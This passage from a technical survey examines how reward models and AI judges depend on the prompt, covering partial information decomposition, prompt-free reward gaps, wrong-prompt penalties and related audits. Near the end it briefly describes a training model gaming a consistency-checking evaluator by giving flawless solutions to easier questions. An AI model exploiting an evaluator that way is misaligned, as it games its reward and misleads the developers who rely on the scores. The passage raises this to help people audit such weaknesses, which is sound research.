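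Liang and colleagues compared BROJA with Williams and Beer's measure on synthetic data. Where the data had only synergy, they gave similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.17 bits. Where all the information was redundant, Williams and Beer's measure also gave 0.15 bits of unique information, while BROJA gave none. An auditor who decomposes a score should make the same comparison on the evaluator's own data. For a shuffled preference label without position bias, the measures covered by the earlier derivation all agree, so the dispute over Riedl's synergy or SLIDER's index would not arise.

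The most useful test to adopt is the one that removes or replaces an input, but with real alternative prompts instead of noise. SLIDER's automatic rewriting could produce those prompts easily, since a language model can change a number or a length request and leave the rest of the text alone. But SLIDER changes both of its sources together, so an auditor would have to rewrite only the prompt and keep the two responses fixed, as in a crossed design.

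## Experiments on how far real evaluators use the prompt

Researchers have swapped, removed and edited the prompts given to real evaluators and measured how the scores changed. Their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a reward model's preferences barely seemed to depend on the prompt. In another, pairing a response with the wrong prompt lowered its score by several standard deviations. None of these experiments measured synergy in bits, but they give an idea of what an audit would find.

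### Reward gaps under random prompts

Mao and colleagues tested the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B on two of its training datasets. For each pair of responses, they calculated the difference in reward, first with the pair's own prompt and then with prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The differences under random prompts centred on the original values. If the model preferred one answer about French history by 2 points, it would typically still prefer that answer by about 2 points when the prompt was about something else.

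This suggests a large response-only preference, but an average can hide reversals. If a gap of 2 became 5 under half of the other prompts and −1 under the rest, the average would still be 2, even though the preference would reverse under half of those prompts. The model had also seen these pairs in training and may have remembered which response won. An unchanged preference under a random prompt is not necessarily a mistake, either.

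### A prompt-free part of the reward gap

To separate the two influences, Mao and colleagues write each reward gap g as a sum:

g(prompt, responses) = g₁(prompt, responses) + g₂(responses).

The prompt-free part, g₂, is the same under every prompt, and the prompt-related part, g₁, is the remainder. Many splits fit this description, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

To set g₂, they average choice probabilities over prompts instead of score gaps, because one extreme score can dominate an average gap. In their example, one response scores 1,000,000 under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the others. A second response scores 0 under that one prompt and 1 under the others. The first response has the higher average score, 1,000 compared with 0.999, although the second wins under 99.9% of prompts.

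Their rule uses four random labels. L is the model's actual preference label, and L₀ is the prompt-free label introduced earlier, drawn with the model's average choice probability over prompts. L₁ and L₂ are the labels the model would give if its gap were only g₁ or only g₂. The split has to satisfy two information constraints:

I(L₁;L₀) = 0

I(L₂;L₀) = I(L₂;L).

Under the first constraint, the prompt-related label gives no information about the prompt-free preference. Under the second, the label from the prompt-free part gives no more information about the actual label than about the prompt-free label. The second constraint holds automatically when g₂ depends only on the responses.

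A useless split also satisfies both constraints. If g₁ is infinitely large and g₂ infinitely negative, L₁ and L₂ never vary, so they carry no information about anything. The method therefore chooses the split that gives L₁ the highest entropy. In the solution, the following holds for every pair of responses:

average over prompts of 1 / (1 + e^−(g − g₂)) = ½.

Once the prompt-free part is removed, the model is equally likely to choose either response, averaged over prompts. L₁ then has its maximum entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the pair doesn't help predict it.

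The left side falls steadily as g₂ rises, so a binary search can find g₂ without training another model. For the earlier pair, with gaps of 3, 2, 1 and −2 under four equally common prompts, suppose g₂ lies between −8 and 8. The search repeatedly tries the midpoint of the range and keeps the half that contains the solution.

| Value tried for g₂ | Average probability | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
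| 0 | 0.671 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 0.379 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.462 | 1 to 1.5 |

The search settles on 1.26. The prompt-related parts are then 1.74, 0.74, −0.26 and −3.26.

The result also depends on how much weight each prompt gets. When the model that wrote the responses is available, Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by how likely that model was to write both responses when given it. Otherwise they give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others. In the example, the original prompt has a gap of 3, and giving it 70% of the weight raises g₂ from 1.26 to 2.46. If it has all the weight, g₂ equals the whole gap, and the prompt-related part is zero. This is the same problem as with the observed pairing, where a pair that occurs under only one prompt has no synergy.

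### Why this is not a partial information decomposition

The method divides the reward gap into two parts, using mutual information only to choose the split. The parts are measured in reward points, can be negative and differ from pair to pair, whereas PID's atoms are measured in bits and averaged over all pairs.

The parts cannot simply be converted into bits either. For the pair above, PID gives 0.086 bits unique to the responses and 0.372 bits of synergy, for a total of 0.458 bits. A label drawn from g₂ alone would have 0.238 bits of response-unique information, and one drawn from g₁ alone would have 0.317 bits of synergy. These add up to 0.555 bits, more than the 0.458 bits in the actual label. The direct link between the two methods is L₀, whose average probability determines the response-unique information.

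The split also assumes that the prompt adds to or subtracts from a fixed preference. But in the earlier reward model, which scores the longer response 3 points higher under "be long" and 1 point higher under "be short", the prompt only changes how strongly the model favours length. The method gives this model a prompt-free part of 2 and prompt-related parts of +1 and −1. A reader could take the −1 to mean that "be short" makes the model favour the shorter response, which it never does.

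Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the additive form may not suit every reward model and advise against using the prompt-related part as a score. They tested their method on an artificial reward that multiplied a length term by a prompt-dependent term. The split was inaccurate, but most pairs with a shorter chosen response still had the smaller prompt-free gaps, as expected for a model biased towards length. The method can therefore help select training examples even when its values are wrong. It does not cover AI judges, whose position bias would make the implied rewards hard to interpret.

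### Training with the prompt-free part

During training, Mao and colleagues calculate g₂ for each pair, which is the chosen response's advantage over the rejected one when the prompt is ignored. They update the model on pairs where this advantage is small and return the others to the dataset for later. When the advantage is large, the model either already makes the right choice for a reason unrelated to the prompt or would strengthen its bias toward such reasons by training on the pair.

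They tested this on the set in which the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. Under standard training, the prompt-free advantage grew quickly for pairs with a longer chosen response and fell for the others. With the new method, the prompt-free advantages stayed close to zero while the prompt-related parts grew. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. On the set with reversed verdicts, average accuracy reached 51.6%, almost matching a model trained only on the original pairs.

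Larger models trained on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs improved more. The average rose from 0.72 to 0.82 for a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and from 0.66 to 0.75 for one based on Mistral-7B. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.89 on reasoning and from 0.67 to 0.81 on safety.

These gains are substantial, but RewardBench presents each pair of responses only under its own prompt. A model could improve on RewardBench by learning better response-only preferences, so the gains don't prove that it relies more on the prompt. The length experiment is better evidence of greater reliance on the prompt, because it tracked the two parts of the gap separately.

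### Removing or shuffling the question

Xu and colleagues studied reward models for mathematics. A language model wrote several solutions to each question, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. The table shows the percentage of selected solutions that were correct, averaged over four benchmarks. "No selection" means taking a single solution without a reward model.

| Solutions and reward model | No selection | Normal | Question removed | Questions shuffled |
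|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, best of 16, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen, best of 16, Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, best of 8, judged by outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, best of 8, judged by steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

In the first row, removing the question lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, about a fifth of the 2.1 points the reward model had added. In the third row, it lowered accuracy by 3 points, or 29% of the 10.4 points added. Most of the benefit therefore remained without the question, though the loss was larger than the first row suggests.

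Shuffling the questions hurt selection much more. With another problem's question attached, both reward models for the Llama solutions did slightly worse than no selection at all. A model that ignored the question would have made the same selections as before. The most natural explanation is that these models use the question when there is one, but can still rank solutions without it because a written solution usually repeats the important numbers and shows what was asked. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether all solutions to a problem received the same wrong question. If the wrong questions differed between solutions to the same problem, those differences would also have disturbed the ranking.

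Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score whether a text is consistent rather than whether the solution answers the question. The results fit this conclusion, but scoring consistency between the question and the solution requires using the prompt, and an audit would count it as synergy. Their section title "Questions Matters Little" accurately describes only the effect of removing the question.

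Random prompts left the average gap unchanged in Mao and colleagues' experiment, yet shuffled questions ruined the selection here. The kind of responses may explain part of the difference. Two answers in a chat dataset can differ in fluency, detail or layout, and a reward model can score the more polished one higher under any prompt. The mathematical solutions all came from the same language model and probably looked alike, so a reward model had fewer such differences to use. Mao and colleagues also measured an average gap, while this experiment measured the choice of the best solution.

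### The penalty for a wrong prompt

*Poolwise* has the largest set of prompt-swapping results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response under its own prompt and under several replacement prompts. They measured the drop in score in standard deviations of the original scores, and counted how often a response scored higher under its own prompt than under all the replacements. The table gives the range across six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the HelpSteer2 validation data.

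| Replacement | Change in score | Own prompt scores highest | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | Drop of 1.09 to 3.65 | 88% to 99% | 20% |
| Four prompts with the most similar wording | Drop of 1.19 to 3.38 | 90% to 98% | 20% |
| Three related tasks | Drop of 1.08 to 2.55 | 94% to 97% | 25% |
| Three paraphrases | Shift of 0.12 to 0.23 either way | | |

Paraphrasing the prompts barely changed the scores, so the models were responding to the prompt's meaning and not just its wording. When a fixed, generic reply replaced the real response, the original prompt scored higher than all four random ones 19% to 21% of the time, about the 20% expected by chance. The models' scores therefore depended on whether the response matched the prompt, and not just on the prompt itself. Three open language models acting as judges also gave the highest score under the right prompt 86% to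 96% of the time on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in which one person rated each response.

Smaller changes in meaning had smaller effects. When the replacement prompt covered only part of the original question, or more than the original, the penalty was between 0.67 and 1.29 standard deviations. For one Skywork model, the penalty on the same data was 3.39 standard deviations for a random prompt but only 1.15 for a narrower question. An evaluator that easily detects an unrelated prompt may therefore give little weight to the details of a request.

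The penalty also depends on the input format. Removing the end-of-text marker reduced the random-prompt penalty from 3.16 to 0.51 standard deviations for the same Skywork model. Auditors should therefore use exactly the developers' intended format, or they may wrongly conclude that a model's scores depend little on the prompt.

### Variation between prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured how much of the variance in scores was between prompts and how much was between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores was between prompts. For human ratings of the same responses, the estimate was −1%, in effect zero. On HelpSteer, the between-prompt share was 45% to 65% for 18 evaluators and 26% for human ratings.

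Much of the variation between prompts remained when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same fixed instruction, because responses to different prompts also differ in topic, length and style. The variation is therefore partly due to the responses, and it does not prove that evaluators depend on the prompt more than people do. Only changing the prompt can separate its effect from that of the responses.

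Replacing the real prompts with the fixed instruction did remove useful information. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a model's average score for the answers to a prompt and people's average rating of them was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts, but only −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The models apparently needed the prompt to tell which sets of answers people would find helpful overall.

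Finally, the researchers fitted one model to all the scores from original, random and fixed prompts, with separate terms for the response, the prompt and whether the two belonged together. Whether they belonged together had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response. Changing from one wrong prompt to another affected a score about as much as changing the response.

### Why a large penalty can leave preferences unchanged

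These results need not contradict those of Mao and colleagues, because a score can depend strongly on the prompt even when the reward gap does not. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 under their own prompt, and 1 and −1 under a wrong one. Each loses 4 points, so the model detects the mismatch. Because the penalty is the same for both, the gap stays at 2 points and the same response still scores higher.

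The possibility of cancellation shows that the two findings are compatible, but not that cancellation happens in practice. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated how closely the gaps in score between responses to the same prompt follow differences in human ratings. The table shows the slope on HelpSteer, in standard deviations of score for each standard deviation of rating. The ratings are always for the original prompt. A positive slope means that the model tends to give higher scores to the responses that people rated higher.

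| Reward model | Own prompt | Fixed instruction | Similar but wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| URM-8B | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

A penalty shared by all the responses to a prompt cannot change this slope, but the slope fell by half or more for every model. It became negative for three models, possibly because a thorough answer to one question is more obviously wrong as an answer to another. For these models, at least, the prompt affects the preferences as well as the scores.

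How much reward models use the prompt varies between models and datasets. On HelpSteer2, Tulu-3's slope fell only from 0.30 to 0.21 under similar but wrong prompts, so most of its preference survived. Mao and colleagues' result for QRM-Llama3-8B should therefore not be taken as typical of all reward models. The slopes also cannot replace a measurement of synergy, because a slope can fall when gaps shrink even if no preference reverses.

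The training objective also affects scores and preferences differently. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on the same preference pairs, some with the Bradley-Terry loss and some to predict human ratings directly. At 1.7 billion parameters, the random-prompt penalty averaged 2.00 standard deviations for the Bradley-Terry models and 2.75 for the rating models, although they chose the better response in 75% and 74% of pairs, respectively. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so it does not directly train a model to apply a penalty that both responses share.

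A penalty that lowers the score of every response to a prompt equally is still useful to developers who keep every response that scores above a fixed threshold, but not to those who only choose the best of several responses to the same prompt.

### Other ways to audit an evaluator

PID measures an amount of information, but does not identify the direction of a preference or the feature behind it. Several other methods provide these.

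Some methods compare reward gaps under matched and mismatched prompts. RRM, a training method based on causal inference, adds newly constructed prompt-response pairs to the training data, which can supply the conflicting preferences that ordinary data lack. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, RRM averaged 0.77 on RewardBench with the Llama model and 0.70 with the Mistral model. Both scores fell between those of standard training and their own method. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski group RRM with a causal decomposition of rewards by Yunsheng Lu and colleagues (2026), because both use reward gaps to detect mismatches that affect one response more than the other. Comparing reward gaps shows which response gains from a change of prompt and by how many points, even if the preference doesn't reverse. Like PID on preference labels, it misses penalties that both responses share.

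Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) use counterfactual prompt probes, which test how a judgement would change if the prompt were different, to calibrate AI judges whose internal workings are hidden. Calibration brings a judge's scores closer to a reference such as human ratings, so, unlike PID, it addresses whether the scores are right.

Another approach is to edit the response and keep the prompt fixed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation names a specific behaviour. To test an explanation, the method rewrites the lower-scoring response to add the behaviour, which should raise the score, and rewrites the higher-scoring response to remove it, which should lower the score. Explanations that pass both tests become training examples of good explanations.

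For the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3, 48% of the explanations from the best version passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an older method that uses a fixed list of attributes. On two other reward models, the best versions reached 41% and 45%. For all three models, more than half of the best version's explanations still failed at least one test, so auditors should test each explanation before relying on it.

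He and colleagues can identify a behaviour that raises the score, such as adding a summary, whereas PID would report only some response-unique information. But a test under a single prompt cannot show whether the reward model scores summaries higher under every prompt or only under prompts that call for one. An auditor could find out by repeating the same edits under both kinds of prompt.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, instead keep the reward model fixed and train a small classifier to predict six qualities from the model's internal vector: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the easier version of their benchmark, UltraRM-13B reached 54.5% on harmlessness and 74.5% on helpfulness, compared with 78.1% and 61.3% for an ordinary chat model of the same size. As with the earlier probes of AI judges, the reward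 model's final score may not use the information that the classifier finds, and that information may come from either the prompt or the response.

| Method | What it changes | What it adds to PID | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-free reward gap | The prompt | Direction and size of the preference for each pair | Effects that are not additive |
| Wrong-prompt penalty | The prompt | Whether the score recognises a mismatch | Whether the preference changes |
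| He and colleagues | One behaviour in the response | Which behaviours raise the score | Whether their effect depends on the prompt |
| Huo and colleagues | Nothing | Which qualities the internal vector contains | Whether the score uses them |

### When a response-only preference is legitimate

Some response-only preferences are correct, although Mao and colleagues treat a large prompt-free gap as a prejudice. A response that contradicts itself is usually worse than one that does not, whatever the prompt. A mathematical solution with an arithmetic mistake is usually worse than one without, which may be why reward models could still select good solutions after Xu and colleagues removed the question. A preference for longer or more technical responses is not correct for every prompt, because a user may want a short or simple answer.

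It is reasonable to call a response-only preference legitimate if the right choice stays the same under all the prompts the evaluator will be given. For example, a preference for correct facts is safe for an evaluator of encyclopedia articles, but it could be wrong for one that also judges fiction or examples of common mistakes.

For this reason, more synergy is not always better. Suppose one response is gibberish in a third of the pairs, and in the rest the responses differ only in length. Half the prompts ask for a long answer and half for a short one. The table shows the information decomposition for three evaluators, in bits.

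| Evaluator | Unique to the responses | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects gibberish, otherwise follows the requested length | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Rejects gibberish, otherwise picks the longer response | 1 | 0 |
| Follows the requested length, even if it means choosing gibberish | 0 | 1 |

The first evaluator is right every time, but the third has more synergy. An auditor who rewarded synergy alone would choose the wrong one.

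A legitimate preference, such as one for internal consistency, can also become unsafe when developers use it to train a language model. Internal consistency is good evidence of quality as long as every solution is an honest attempt at the question. But a model in training could learn to give a flawless solution to an easier question, and an evaluator that checks only for consistency would score it highly. Auditors should therefore test an evaluator on responses that are good in themselves but answer the wrong question, especially if it will supply rewards for training.

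### Why human labels need the same analysis

The criterion requires knowing the right choice under each prompt, which for most tasks means asking people. Existing human labels are not enough because people judged each pair only under its own prompt, so their labels would show no synergy either. Mao and colleagues avoided this in their set with reversed verdicts by labelling the copied pairs automatically, which works for length but not for accuracy or tone.

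An auditor can instead show people the same pairs under the same prompts that the evaluator was given. With 100 pairs, four prompts per pair and three people per combination, this takes 1,200 judgements. The auditor can then use the same procedure to calculate the response-unique information and synergy in the human labels.

Even if these totals match, the auditor has to compare the choices pair by pair and prompt by prompt. An evaluator that always chose gibberish but otherwise followed the requested length would have exactly the same atoms as the first evaluator in the table. The most useful cases are those where people reverse their preference and the evaluator does not, or the other way round.

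Disagreement between people can lower the synergy in human labels, which complicates the comparison with an evaluator. Suppose the right choice reverses under half of the prompts. An evaluator that is always right then has 1 bit of synergy, while human labels that are each right only 80% of the time have 0.278 bits. The evaluator's synergy is higher only because its labels are less noisy. Taking the majority of several people's judgements reduces this difference.

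People may also have response-only biases, such as a liking for length or confident language, and the way researchers collect ratings can matter too. Differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variation in human helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer, where people rated each response independently, and about 0% on HelpSteer2, where they rated the responses to a prompt in sequence. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski caution that the datasets also differ in their responses and raters, so the rating procedure may not be the cause. If people favour length regardless of the prompt, an evaluator trained to agree with them will learn to do the same, and comparing it with their labels will not reveal the bias. At least some test pairs should therefore have a right answer that does not depend on opinion, as when the prompt asks for one word or a reply in French.
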